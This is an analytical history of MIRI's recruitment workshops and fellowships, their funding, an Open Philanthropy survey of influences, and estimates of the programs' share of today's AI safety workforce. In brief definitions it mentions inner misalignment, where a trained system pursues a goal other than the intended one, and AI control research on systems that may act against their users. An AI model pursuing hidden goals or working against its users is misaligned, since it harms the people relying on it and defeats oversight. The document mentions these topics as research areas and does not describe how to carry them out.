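Milchior also left without knowing what he could usefully do about AI safety. A staff member suggested that he read the problems on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, and write down any ideas he had. He thought this would be interesting, but he needed a job and doubted that he could achieve much part-time. For people MIRI turned down, the workshop could be a free and stimulating holiday with no obvious next step. This is only one person's account, but by CFAR's count about 95% of workshop places had not yet led to a job or internship in technical safety research.

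### The summer fellowships, 2017–2019

The summer fellowship grew from 14 people in 2016 to 20 in 2017, 30 in 2018 and 31 in 2019, for a total of 81 places from 2017 to 2019. The organisers had renamed it the AI Summer Fellows Program by 2018 but went back to the old name in 2019. It lasted 18 days in 2018 and 14 in 2019. As before, it combined CFAR's classes with an introduction to alignment and several days of research.

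Applications to MIRI grew faster than places, from 50 for 20 places in 2017 to more than 170 for 30 places in 2018. Extra money could therefore have paid for more places, provided that MIRI's researchers had time to teach. There seems to be no published comparison of the 2018 fellows with the roughly 140 applicants who did not get a place.

MIRI thought the 2018 program had worked better than earlier ones, both in the research participants did and in the collaborations they started. But the participants included MIRI's six summer interns, so some of the places went to people it had already found. Many of the interns also met their counterparts from CHAI at a weekend workshop that August, which CHAI (2018) described as the second such workshop. This was community building on a small scale, between two groups that approached alignment quite differently.

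In July 2018 the organisers gave the fellows a whole day to write up their ideas for the Alignment Forum. *AI Alignment Writing Day 2018* (2018) collects the 28 resulting posts. The organisers held another writing day in 2019. That summer, outsiders could read the fellows' ideas more easily than the findings of most MIRI staff.

MIRI's *September 2019 Newsletter* (2019) singled out posts by Daniel Kokotajlo, Evan Hubinger, John Wentworth and Adele Lopez. Kokotajlo later became well known for his forecasts of AI progress, and Wentworth for his independent research on alignment. That November, the Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations for projects meant to protect humanity's future, gave Wentworth $30,000. Hubinger had already been one of the 2018 interns, so the 2019 fellowship cannot have introduced him to alignment.

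MIRI deserves more credit for Hubinger's internship. By the end of 2018 he was writing a paper with Scott Garrabrant and three others on what they called the inner alignment problem, the danger that a system trained to pursue one goal will end up pursuing another. The paper came out in 2019, and researchers still use the term. Because the paper is about trained systems, as nearly all advanced AI systems now are, even a donor who dismissed agent foundations could value it.

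### Paying people to retrain

Open Philanthropy's $150,000 grant for retraining was the only grant to MIRI in these years for a purpose that outsiders could easily check. Shlegeris ran the program and took no formal applications. He chose people he had met while recruiting, and looked for those already fairly sure they wanted to work on AI safety.

By late summer 2018 he had made two grants, and he later reported on three. Two recipients had finished and one was still going. Both who finished had reproduced several published results in deep reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. One of them then got a job in AI safety, and the other took a job in data science and hoped to work on safety later.

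One career change out of two is a good rate, though the numbers are far too small to show much. Because Shlegeris preferred people who were already fairly sure, the stipends probably sped up their move more than they inspired it, which was the purpose of the grant. Three recipients is a low number for $150,000. They would have received $50,000 each if all of the money went to them, but some of it may have remained unspent.

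Shlegeris found everyone in the program through MIRI's own recruiting, so the program was also narrow and depended on the workshops and interviews that other grants paid for.

### Larger grants with shorter explanations

| Award | Funder | Amount | Published basis for the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2018 | EA Funds | $488,994 | Roughly the number of staff |
| February 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $2,652,500 over two years | Average of a committee's votes |
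| February 2020 | Open Philanthropy | $7,703,750 over two years | Average of a committee's votes |

The first of these came from the Long-Term Future Fund, one of several funds run by EA Funds, which pools money from many donors and lets a manager decide where it goes. The manager was Nick Beckstead, who had led Open Philanthropy's investigation of MIRI in 2016. EA Funds' *July 2018* (2018) reports that MIRI received more than half of the roughly $917,000 the fund paid out in that round, and CFAR received $174,021.

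Beckstead wanted the grantees to use the money to save their employees' time or make them more productive, although they could spend it on other things. He set the amounts roughly in proportion to each organisation's staff, with some extra for MIRI, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *July 2018* (2018). The grants may have been a good use of money, but they had little to do with whether MIRI's research was promising or its workshops effective, and the report contains no opinion on either. The fund gave MIRI another $190,000 in three smaller grants by March 2020.

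MIRI had other donors who did not ask for a public evaluation. Two anonymous investors in the cryptocurrency Ethereum gave it slightly over $1 million each, one in 2017 and one in 2018. With this money, MIRI's growth depended more on finding people than on finding donors, which was a good reason to spend heavily on recruitment.

Open Philanthropy's 2019 grant was the first for which it listed the recruitment programs among MIRI's plans. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) lists alignment research, a summer fellows program, workshops for computer scientists and internships as planned activities. The grant was for general support, so MIRI could divide it among these as it liked. Open Philanthropy explained its decision only by writing that it saw the pros and cons much as it had before, and that its Committee for Effective Altruism Support had set the amount.

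Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes how the committee set the size of grants. A small group of staff and trusted outside advisers read materials submitted by the grantees and met to discuss them. Each member then voted on how to divide a fixed budget among several organisations, and Open Philanthropy paid out the average. If three members voted to give MIRI $1 million, $2 million and $6 million, MIRI would receive $3 million, a figure that none of them had proposed or could give a reason for. One member may have been thinking of AIRCS and another of secret research that looked promising, and nobody could work out those reasons from the average.

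The same committee set the 2020 figure in the same way, and Open Philanthropy again referred readers to its earlier explanations for the pros and cons. It did not list the workshops or fellowships this time, although MIRI was free to spend the money on them. About $1.46 million of the grant was to come from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. Open Philanthropy later dropped its partnership with him and found the money elsewhere, so the total did not change, according to a note added to MIRI's *April 2020 Newsletter* (2020).

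By 2020, Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI had far outgrown its published reasons for making them. The 2020 grant and the second half of the 2019 grant together gave MIRI $4.38 million a year, nearly nine times the $500,000 that Open Philanthropy had chosen in 2016 to signal moderate approval. MIRI (2020) expected this to cover roughly 60% of its budget for the next two years, although Open Philanthropy had said in 2017 that it usually gave no more than half. Open Philanthropy's published reasons still came from its 2016 and 2017 write-ups, which discussed research that outsiders could read and people MIRI had influenced years earlier.

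The committee may have known much more than it published. Its members were close to the organisations, and MIRI could have shown them unpublished results or a list of the people it had hired through AIRCS. AIRCS could reasonably have counted as the kind of new benefit that Open Philanthropy had said in 2016 might justify renewing its support. But Open Philanthropy did not say that it had counted AIRCS this way, or give any figures for the workshops.

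Open Philanthropy warned others against relying on its judgement, writing that it could not oversee these grantees as well as it would have liked and that individual donors seemed to think its investigations went deeper than they did. Anyone who gave to MIRI in 2020 because Open Philanthropy had just awarded it $7.7 million was relying on a vote whose reasons had not been published.

### An outside reviewer

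Larks, a pseudonymous donor, wrote an annual comparison of AI safety organisations for the EA Forum, judging what each had produced during the year against its budget. This method works badly for an organisation that keeps its output secret. In the comparison for 2018, Larks praised MIRI's past work as groundbreaking and hard to replace, but decided not to donate, after many years of donating, because MIRI now disclosed too little. Larks also noted that MIRI already had large reserves and one of the biggest budgets in the field.

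Larks thought much better of AIRCS, whose workshops seemed very valuable as an "on-ramp for technically talented researchers". Larks considered the shortage of such routes one of the main things holding the field back. This is probably the clearest praise any independent reviewer gave MIRI's recruitment in these years, but it was a judgement about what the field needed, and Larks did not count how many participants had changed careers.

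MIRI would have spent part of any unrestricted gift on the secret research, so giving to MIRI was a poor way for a donor who agreed with Larks on both points to support the workshops. One reader of the comparison asked why CFAR did not have its own entry, given how highly Larks rated the workshops. At the end of 2019, CFAR had enough money for about another year and said it could fairly easily run more workshops with more staff, so it was probably the better choice for such a donor.

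## 2020–2021: a survey measures who influenced people in the field

One of Open Philanthropy's original reasons for funding MIRI was that MIRI had inspired useful people, but the foundation had not published their names or number. In autumn 2020 it asked about 200 people what had led them to their work, listing MIRI among the possible influences.

Open Philanthropy published the results the following August as *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (2021), a series of EA Forum posts by Eli Rose, who ran the survey with Claire Zabel. "LT" stands for longtermist, someone who gives great weight to how today's choices will affect the distant future. Many respondents worked on AI risk or planned to. Others had chosen biosecurity or were trying to grow the effective altruism movement, and quite a few were undecided.

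### The respondents

Rose and Zabel asked well-connected people in each field to recommend candidates. Under Open Philanthropy's standard, an adviser should be willing to spend a few hours a year helping the candidate, and should rather see their second-favourite organisation lose a one-time $150,000 donation than see the candidate permanently barred from the field. Candidates were also supposed to be fairly new, meaning that the advisers had come to think much more highly of their careers since mid-2017.

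Open Philanthropy invited 242 people to complete a survey of around three hours and paid $200 to each person who finished. Of those invited, 217 (about 90%) did so. Rose reports that 61% of the respondents had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities and 39% had a doctorate or were working towards one.

The $150,000 standard gives a rough idea of what a recruit was worth to a funder. The AIRCS workshops may have cost about half that, or $72,000 before salaries, for each career they influenced.

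### Four ways to measure influence

Respondents first described, in their own words, whatever had most increased the good they expected to do, including events from their teenage years. Only then did they see a list of 34 influences connected with effective altruism: organisations, written works, and places to meet or talk. Open Philanthropy turned the answers into four measures:

| Measure | What respondents did | How Rose scored it |
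|---|---|---|
| Top factors | Named the four most important things in their own story | Share of all the things that anyone named |
| Free-text mentions | Wrote freely about what had mattered | Share of respondents who mentioned the influence at all |
| Impact points | Rated each of the 34 influences | Share of the total points |
| Top influences | Chose the three that had helped most, with the list in front of them | Share of all choices |

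An influence earned 1 impact point from each respondent it had slightly helped, 3 from each it had helped and 10 from each it had helped a lot. It lost the same amounts for hindering them. If a respondent ticked both "slightly hindered" and "helped", Rose averaged –1 and 3, so the influence gained 1 point. Respondents could use the strongest ratings only three times each.

A program that greatly affects a few people does best on the measures of top factors and top influences, while a website that slightly helps thousands does better on mentions. MIRI's summer fellowships took at most about 30 people a year, so MIRI had its best chance of scoring well on the first two measures.

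Rose also calculated versions of the measures that gave more weight to people whose careers seemed likely to do more good. Rose and Zabel did not know enough about all 217 people to set the weights, so they asked a few advisers and the Committee for Effective Altruism Support, which had set the size of MIRI's last two large grants. One adviser gave everyone a provisional weight, the others changed those they disagreed with, and Rose averaged the results. Most weights were below 100 and a few were far higher. Open Philanthropy called the weights highly uncertain, but leaving out the bottom 30% of respondents made little difference to the main results.

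### Where MIRI and its offshoots ranked

Seven influences scored well on most measures: 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA, which runs the movement's main conferences), local and university groups, FHI, and the writings of Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Peter Singer. Rose put OpenAI, CFAR and LessWrong in a second tier because their scores varied more from measure to measure. CFAR was there because of its own workshops and its part in AIRCS and the summer fellowships.

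MIRI is in neither tier. It may still have ranked in the lower part of the top ten on one measure, which would not have qualified it for either tier. Open Philanthropy kept the scores of influences outside the top ten private because it thought readers might form a worse impression of low scorers than the evidence justified.

Open Philanthropy reports that CFAR came fourth on the unweighted count of top factors, although fewer than 16 of the 217 respondents named it. MIRI would presumably be in one of the tiers if it had ranked higher than CFAR, so probably even fewer people named MIRI. With counts this small, four or five people could move an organisation several places.

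However, three of the ten best-performing influences came out of MIRI's early years: Yudkowsky's writing, LessWrong and CFAR. This is probably the best quantitative evidence that MIRI's influence extended well beyond its mathematics. Respondents were describing their own experience, and many had never worked for MIRI and had no reason to defend it.

The survey gives donors a better reason to reward MIRI for its past work than to expect similar benefits from a donation in 2020. CFAR had been independent since 2012, a new team had run LessWrong since about 2017, and the essays were free online whether or not MIRI received more money. A donor who wanted more of what respondents had valued could have given to CFAR or to LessWrong's new team.

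The highest-scoring of the 34 community-building efforts earned about 40 times as many impact points as the lowest-scoring, and none earned more than 10% of the total. Rose had thought it plausible that a few were more than 100 times as influential as the others. The narrower spread makes it less likely that MIRI's contribution was negligible. But Rose did not adjust the scores for cost, which matters a great deal for MIRI. Its budget was around $7 million a year by 2020, judging by what it said Open Philanthropy's grant would cover, and most of that paid for research.

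### Dividing a vote between MIRI and CFAR

When a respondent mentioned AIRCS or the summer fellowship, Rose gave MIRI and CFAR half a vote each. Anna Salamon of CFAR, who had worked for both organisations, had recommended this split.

An equal split is reasonable, since neither organisation could easily have run the programs alone, but one could argue for other splits. Any fixed ratio ignores differences between participants. For example, MIRI probably deserves more credit for someone who joined the field because of a conversation about AI timelines, and CFAR for someone who decided to leave a dull job during a rationality class.

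The survey listed Yudkowsky's writing separately, and respondents were supposed to leave it out when they rated LessWrong. Rose also credited named people separately from their employers, so if a respondent thanked a MIRI researcher by name for a long talk, the credit went to the researcher rather than to MIRI. This could matter for an organisation that influenced people largely through conversation. When Rose divided the top factors among organisations, individuals, written works and discussion groups, individuals received about 30% of the credit.

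The raw answers are private, but invented numbers can show how much these rules matter. Suppose respondents make 600 choices, of which 12 name MIRI itself, another 12 name AIRCS or the summer fellowship, and 30 name Yudkowsky's writing.

| Rule | MIRI's votes | MIRI's share |
|---|---|---|
| CFAR gets all credit for the joint programs | 12 | 2% |
| MIRI and CFAR split the joint programs (the survey's rule) | 18 | 3% |
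| MIRI gets all credit for the joint programs | 24 | 4% |
| MIRI gets half the joint programs and half of Yudkowsky's writing | 33 | 5.5% |
| MIRI gets all of both | 54 | 9% |

The ratio Salamon suggested can change MIRI's figure by only one percentage point either way. How Yudkowsky's writing is treated matters far more, and could move MIRI from a minor influence to one of the leading ones.

Whether to count his writing depends on which funding decision is being judged. Donors in 2007 helped pay his salary while he spent much of his time writing essays, so anyone judging their gifts should count the essays in MIRI's favour. He might have written some of them without the institute, but probably fewer, since he would have needed another job. A donor deciding in 2020 whether to expand MIRI's research team should mostly leave the essays out.

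### When three organisations claim the same recruit

Rose's half-votes at least ensure that each answer counts once. Organisations that report their own successes have no such rule. Suppose a physics student becomes a safety researcher, but would have stayed in physics if any one of an online essay, a workshop or a stipend had been missing. If the writer, the workshop's hosts and the funder all claim credit for her, their combined total is three researchers instead of one.

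The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, divides credit so that the shares add up to the actual result. If the influences arrive one at a time, each one's share is the difference it makes when it arrives, averaged over every possible order. Three influences can arrive in six orders. Only the last arrival makes a difference, because all three are necessary. Each influence comes last in two of the six orders, so each gets credit for a third of a researcher.

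Claims based on counterfactual impact can also add up to less than the total impact. Suppose another student reads both Yudkowsky's essays and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and either would have been enough to persuade him. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero, even though he would have stayed away if both had been missing. The Shapley value gives each author half the credit. This case probably became more common after 2014, when people could more easily encounter the argument outside MIRI, so counting only MIRI's counterfactual impact could understate its role in those years.

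The number a donor should use depends on what the other donors are doing. Suppose a donor values the physicist's career at $300,000, and the essay and the stipend will be there anyway. If the workshop will close without $200,000, the donor should pay, because the physicist would not become a researcher without the workshop. A donor who went only by the Shapley value would put the workshop's worth at $100,000 and wrongly refuse.

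But if three donors are each deciding whether to fund one of the three influences, and all reason in the first way, each might pay $200,000, for a total of $600,000 on something worth $300,000. Capping each payment at the Shapley value would prevent this. MIRI's case was often closer to this second case, since Open Philanthropy funded MIRI, CFAR and 80,000 Hours, and could have counted the same person in favour of all three.

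Shapley values are less objective than they look, because the shares depend on how one counts the participants. If a recruit needed Yudkowsky's essays, MIRI's researchers and CFAR's teachers, each gets a third, so MIRI gets two thirds if the essays belong to it. If MIRI and the essays count as one participant, MIRI and CFAR get half each. The shares change again if the recruit, who did the work, is also counted.

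The method also requires us to know what would have happened with every combination of influences. Three influences have eight combinations, and the 34 on Open Philanthropy's list have over 17 billion. Many people would struggle to answer that question about their own life for even one combination. Rose and Zabel told respondents that they would ask whether another event would have had a similar effect, but none of the four published measures adjusts for the answers. Their half-votes are only a convention for dividing credit. They match the Shapley value if MIRI and CFAR were both necessary, or if either alone would have been enough.

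### From 100 attendees to three recruits

In a second invented example, two organisations run a workshop together for 100 people, and 20 of them later enter the field. Without the workshop, 30% of the 20 would not have entered, so it added six people. If the hosts share the credit equally, each can claim three. The hosts could honestly advertise that 20 alumni work in the field, nearly seven times as many as either can claim after these corrections.

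If the workshop cost $240,000, that is $12,000 for each of the 20 entrants but $40,000 for each of the six who would not otherwise have entered. If the two hosts split both the bill and the credit equally, the cost per recruit stays at $40,000, because each host spends $120,000 on three people. But if one host pays the whole bill and claims only half the credit, its cost per recruit rises to $80,000. With AIRCS, a fair calculation for MIRI would have to either include CFAR's staff time as well as MIRI's payments or divide both the costs and the credit between the two organizations.

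The 30% strongly affects the answer and is the hardest number to find. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that helps university researchers who study such risks, asked 58 people it had worked with about their projects. The 28 who replied in January 2022 estimated that 35% of the projects would not have happened without BERI, and that another 54% would have happened anyway, but more slowly or with more effort. This is weak support for 30%, because the survey covered projects rather than careers and the replies came from people BERI had helped. But a large share of workshop participants would probably also have reached the same careers anyway, more slowly or with more effort.

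The value of bringing people into the field sooner depends on how long they would otherwise have taken. If another ten of the 20 entrants came one year earlier because of the workshop, it added ten years of work, or about one ten-year career, and the total would rise from six to seven. If they came three years earlier, the total would rise to nine.

If we apply the same 30% to the 12 AIRCS graduates who had found safety jobs or internships by the end of 2019, the workshops added about four people, or two for each host. CFAR's own figure of nine may include people whom the workshops only helped to start sooner.

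### The people nobody asked

Rose acknowledges that the survey mainly records success stories. This leaves it open to survivorship bias, the error of judging a process only by those who came through it. The survey has very little information on people who started towards this kind of work but gave up, or who might have started under other conditions.

Suppose a workshop brings ten people into the field and puts off ten others who would otherwise have joined. The field is no larger than it would have been without the workshop. But a survey of people in the field would include the ten who are grateful for the workshop and miss the ten it put off.

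This is a serious problem for judging MIRI, because Open Philanthropy worried that MIRI put off mainstream AI researchers. Anyone who had avoided the subject for that reason would not have been invited, and neither would most of the people who attended AIRCS and went back to programming.

Rose classed ten of the 34 influences as rationalist, meaning they were part of the community around LessWrong or close to it. Respondents who had an opinion were more often negative about these ten than about the others, though some rationalist organisations and writings scored well. MIRI was very probably one of the ten, but its ratings are private.

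Few respondents reported harm. For nearly every influence, negative ratings made up less than 10% of the impact points. That is reassuring about people who stayed in the field, but people who left would have been the most likely to give strong negative ratings.

### An uneven window on MIRI's history

The average respondent first heard of effective altruism or related ideas in 2015, and Open Philanthropy thinks it often took people another two to four years to become prominent enough for an adviser to recommend. Rose's impression is that most of the recorded effects happened between 2015 and 2018.

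Those years include the first four summer fellowships, so the survey was a fair test of the fellowships, at least for people who stayed in the field, but a poor test of nearly everything earlier. Holden Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn had met the institute's ideas long before 2015 and were established by mid-2017, so neither counted as a recent arrival. The institute's influence on such people is a large part of the case for rewarding it, but their answers could not raise its score. The high ranking of Yudkowsky's writing is more impressive because much of it was already several years old when the typical respondent found it.

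The survey also came too early to measure most of AIRCS's influence, because many people who attended in 2019 would have been too new for an adviser to notice by 2020. CFAR's second-tier place and MIRI's absence may therefore understate the joint programs' eventual influence.

Rose's sample also covered several fields, whereas MIRI worked on only one. Biosecurity researchers, for example, had little reason to attend a workshop on AI alignment, but their answers counted in the same totals. MIRI's share among technical AI researchers alone would almost certainly have been higher, and that figure is more useful to a donor who cares mainly about AI safety.

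### A funder studying its own grantees

Open Philanthropy chose the respondents, weighted their careers and funded many of the organisations they rated. It knew who the respondents were, and some may have hoped for a grant. Some advisers worked at organisations on the list. Leaders of MIRI, CFAR, FHI, CEA and 80,000 Hours commented on the design. Their comments could have affected the wording or the choice of items, but they did not choose the answers, so the selection of respondents is probably the larger worry.

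The results depended a lot on how the questions were asked. Open Philanthropy, which advised readers to mostly ignore its own score, came first or second on the two measures for which respondents saw the list of names, but 13th or 15th when they answered from memory. The student and local groups came first or tied for first when people answered from memory, but fourth or seventh when they saw the list. In a sample of 50 people, about a fifth named one organisation or work as a top factor and later chose another over it from the list. Rose suspected that some people, when asked whether an organisation had helped them, instead answered whether they liked it.

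The choice of people is harder to correct. Open Philanthropy counted people as promising if its advisers thought they were, and those advisers moved in the same circles as people at the organisations on the list. MIRI could have inspired an excellent researcher whom none of the advisers knew, and the survey would have missed her. But the advisers' knowledge also helped them find people whom an open survey would have mixed with casual supporters.

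*EA Survey 2020*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, was open to anyone in the movement and had about ten times as many respondents as Open Philanthropy's survey. Respondents most often chose personal contacts, 80,000 Hours, GiveWell and local groups as influences. Groups and 80,000 Hours did well in both surveys, so their success probably does not depend on whom Open Philanthropy happened to know.

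### The rival recruiters

The groups are therefore a serious alternative for a donor who wants recruits. Respondents named 66 of them. Open Philanthropy reports that university groups received 64% of the impact points for all groups (76% after weighting), and that those at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard alone received 44% (53% after weighting). The best groups drew on many able students nearby, whereas MIRI flew people to California.

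This comparison is not quite fair to MIRI. Many respondents had founded or organised the groups they praised, and students who organise a group may already be the most likely to join the field. There were also hardly any such groups when MIRI was recruiting in 2010. But by 2020, some of the money that went to MIRI could have paid for an organiser at a university without a strong group. Rose saw room for more organising at Princeton and MIT.

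Respondents' answers also gave some support to SPARC, a summer program for school students and one of the institute's less visible bets. On average, respondents first heard of these ideas at 20 and thought 16 would have been the best age. Many wished they had known of them before choosing what to study. Open Philanthropy took this as a meaningful sign in favour of reaching people at school, even though it allowed that people probably overestimate how receptive they were when younger. The survey didn't measure how many 16-year-olds would have ignored the ideas, and SPARC had few early pupils.

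### No published repeat

Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published a repeat of its survey. A second survey in 2022 or 2023 would have covered the people who attended AIRCS in its last two years, and those who first read about AI risk after 2018. Open Philanthropy could also have asked the original 217 whether they were still in the field. It lent its questionnaire to CFAR and 80,000 Hours for their own evaluations, but kept those answers out of the report.

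The open survey of the effective altruism movement continued, and *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* reports answers from about 1,850 people. But it is a poor substitute for a survey of people in the field, because few people interested in effective altruism do technical research on AI, and those who left the movement are again unlikely to answer.

The Open Philanthropy team responsible for this kind of grant later wrote that it had become more confident in its past decisions, because most of its grantees seemed to be bringing in promising people at a good rate. The team may well have been right, and it had more information than it could publish. But its judgement covered all its movement-building grants, so a donor still could not learn from it how many recruits MIRI's programs had produced.

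## 2021–2026: the programs end, and what share of today's workforce they reached

MIRI ran its last AIRCS workshops in late 2019 and early 2020, shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic made four-day residential workshops for 15 people impossible. The 2019 summer fellowship also seems to have been the last. By 2023 MIRI had noted on its AIRCS page, without giving a reason, that it was not planning any workshops but might run more in the future.

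The workshops stopped because of the pandemic and never restarted, probably because MIRI had few jobs left to offer. It had designed AIRCS mainly to find engineers for the research push it began in 2017. In December 2020 Soares wrote that this push had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. According to a later strategy update, MIRI then spent two years looking for a better plan. MIRI (2025) reports that its yearly spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020, when its team was at its largest, to $5.4 million in 2022.

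The workshops could have continued without the research, since most of the teaching did not depend on it. But MIRI had little reason to pay for them once it stopped hiring engineers, and nobody seems to have taken them over. The recruitment ended when MIRI lost faith in the research, so donors who doubted the research but gave to support recruitment were relying on the research more than they may have realised.

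### MIRI returns to persuasion

MIRI settled on its new plan in 2023. Its priorities, in order, were to persuade the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, to help a broad public understand why, and to do research. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the first since July 2022, announced these priorities and a new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, previously MIRI's chief operating officer.

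MIRI had become less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time. Some of its staff found GPT-4 more impressive than they had expected, and MIRI also found the public more receptive than expected. In March 2023 Yudkowsky argued in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs, and his article was the most visited page on the magazine's website for a week.

Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025 and reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recall that Congressman Brad Sherman held it up in Congress the following January. MIRI has since started a news channel, AI StopWatch, and publishes memos for policymakers. In November 2026 it launched an advertising campaign intended for cinemas. The LessWrong user rcc (2026) doubted that the advertisement would persuade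 anyone new, because it didn't define superintelligence or explain why superintelligence would kill people.

MIRI has gone back to something like the movement-building it gave up in 2013, with voters and officials as its audience instead of programmers. Drawing attention to the problem was a by-product of MIRI's work when donors gave for that reason in 2016, but by 2026 it is the main work. Donors who give for that reason now can judge MIRI by whether it persuades people.

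One MIRI staff member added a dissent to the strategy update, arguing that research was still MIRI's comparative advantage and that it should do more experimental work to support regulators. A reader of the update complained that MIRI would win little political influence but would succeed in putting people off technical research. There is no evidence that this has happened on any scale, but a student who believes MIRI's present message, that technical work will very probably come too late, has less reason to take it up than a student who attended a MIRI workshop in 2015.

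### Who pays for MIRI now, and who trains there

MIRI relied for several years on large gifts from 2020 and 2021. Open Philanthropy seems to have given it no general support after the two-year grant of 2020. When MIRI finally held a fundraiser, in December 2025, it asked for $6 million and warned that it did not know how many past funders would support its new work. Donors gave just over $1.8 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes Jaan Tallinn's money, added $1.6 million in matching funds. The total was a little over half of the target, and MIRI expected to spend about $8 million in 2026.

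Tallinn's support is itself a return on the institute's early outreach, and an unusually easy one to trace.

Hardly anyone now seems to argue that donors should fund MIRI as a training ground, and MIRI itself does not. In a forum discussion of the fundraiser, MIRI said donations had paid for alignment papers in the past and, more recently, for the book and its governance team's work. In the appeal itself, MIRI mentions training only briefly. It says its governance team has supervised and mentored junior researchers through other organisations' programs, and adds in a footnote that it plans to do more mentoring of people who might contribute to its research agenda or to technical governance more broadly. Technical governance is the study of how to enforce rules on AI in practice, such as how inspectors could tell what a data centre is computing.

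MIRI still runs a small program. In December, Brewer and Barnett (2025) announced an eight-week fellowship with its governance team, mostly remote, with a stipend of $1,200 a week. One of its main goals was to find full-time staff. Example projects included studies of the American president's legal power to stop AI development and of whether existing AI chips are secure enough for inspectors to rely on.

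MIRI now also relies on programs that others run. One of its governance researchers, Robi Rahman, has offered a project through SPAR, which matches newcomers with mentors. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* lists an Oxford mathematics student who had worked with Redwood Research, was doing her fellowship project with staff of the UK's AI Security Institute, and was going on to work at MIRI. Three other organisations had helped to train her before she arrived, whereas in 2015 MIRI was almost the only place where such a student could have started.

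### How many people work on AI safety

We need the size of today's AI safety workforce to estimate what share of it came through MIRI's programs. The most detailed recent count, from September 2025, adds up estimates of how many full-time workers each organisation devotes to AI safety. The total is about 600 people in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. A similar count found about 400 people in 2022.

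These totals are rough. The compiler found organisations with the help of an AI search tool and estimated their staff from their websites. One group appears twice. A reader from CHAI, the Berkeley centre, put its technical staff at 18 instead of the ten listed, and pointed out that Chinese groups were largely missing. A reader from a Cambridge centre listed as having 25 people thought only about a quarter of its work was relevant. The count leaves out researchers who do safety work at institutions that do not describe themselves as doing it.

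In her Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. That is close to the technical half of the 2025 count, so the two estimates differ less than they seem to. Allowing for growth since 2025 and the groups that count missed, the field probably has between 1,100 and 2,000 full-time workers in 2026.

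### From places filled to people in the field

Attendance figures give an upper limit on the share of today's workforce that the programs reached. The table starts with the number of places in each program, subtracts repeat visits, and then applies a guess at how many of those people work on AI safety today.

| Program | Places filled | Different people | Share now in the field (guess) | People now in the field |
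|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research workshops 2013–2016 and the 2016 colloquium | About 240 | About 120 | 20–35% | 24–42 |
| Summer fellowships, 2015–2019 | About 115 | About 105 | 20–40% | 21–42 |
| AIRCS, 2018–2020 | About 290 | About 260 | 8–15% | 21–39 |
| MIRIx local groups | Not known | About 170 | 3–7% | 5–12 |

Some of the attendance figures are also estimates. MIRI counted about 85 people at MIRIx groups by early 2015, and the table uses twice that number as an estimate of the total by the time the program faded. The figures of 20 fellows in 2015 and two AIRCS workshops in early 2020 are assumptions.

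The four programs reached about 650 people, or about 590 if one in ten attended more than one program. If all 590 worked on AI safety today, they would make up just over half of a field of 1,100 people, or 30% of a field of 2,000. These shares are upper limits for any estimate based on attendance, and the true share must be far lower because most participants went back to their old careers.

The guesses in the fourth column are based on the few recorded results. MIRI had hired about 15% of its 2013 workshop guests by late 2015, and others later did safety work elsewhere. The range for AIRCS goes up to three times the 5% that CFAR had counted by the end of 2019. Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for the summer fellows, so their range is wide.

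After removing one in ten for overlap, the total is 65 to 120 people, which is 6% to 11% of a field of 1,100, or 3% to 6% of a field of 2,000.

As a rough check, 38 of the 66 technical alignment researchers in CFAR's 2019 count, or 58%, had attended a workshop. If all 38 still worked in the field, they would be about 6% of the 600 or so technical researchers in the 2025 count. The programs reached most of the field when it was small, but it has since grown mainly by recruiting people they hadn't reached.

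The programs may not have recruited everyone they reached. If 30% of the 65 to 120 people would not have entered the field without them (the rate earlier examples took from BERI's survey), MIRI and CFAR together added about 20 to 36 people, or between 1% and 3% of the present workforce. This share doesn't measure how much each person contributes, and people who entered early have had longer to reach senior posts.

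MIRI could have replaced most of these guesses with facts. It published the names of everyone at its research workshops from 2013 to 2016, and an assistant could probably trace all 83 people online in a week. But MIRI seems never to have published a study of its alumni. CFAR's 2019 count comes closest, and it stops before most of the later careers began.

### Some of the alumni

Public records do let us follow a few people.

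| Person | Contact with MIRI | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Intern in 2018, later on the research staff | Leads a team at Anthropic that looks for flaws in the company's safety methods |
| Buck Shlegeris | Research staff, taught at AIRCS | Runs Redwood Research |
| Andrew Critch | Workshops, then research staff from 2015 | Founded BERI |
| Paul Christiano | Five workshops, 2012–2014 | Founded the Alignment Research Center |
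| Daniel Kokotajlo | Summer fellow in 2019 | Founded the AI Futures Project |
| John Wentworth | Summer fellow in 2019 | Independent research, mentor at MATS |

Four of the six have founded or run organisations, and most of their later work had little to do with agent foundations. Redwood studies "AI control", ways to get useful work out of AI systems that may be trying to act against the people using them. The evaluation team at Christiano's centre became METR, which measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete by themselves. A donor who had expected MIRI's mathematics to fail could reasonably be pleased with this.

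MIRI's role varies a lot from person to person. Hubinger is probably the strongest example of its influence. He interned at MIRI as a student, began his best-known paper within months, and later joined the staff. Shlegeris spent several years at MIRI before Redwood existed and learned a good deal there about recruiting engineers, though he already cared about AI risk when he applied.

Christiano was publishing his own ideas about alignment by the time MIRI's workshops became regular, so crediting MIRI with METR would be odd. Critch had helped found CFAR before he attended a workshop. Kokotajlo had begun to work on AI forecasting before his two weeks at the summer fellowship in 2019, and his career would probably look much the same without it.

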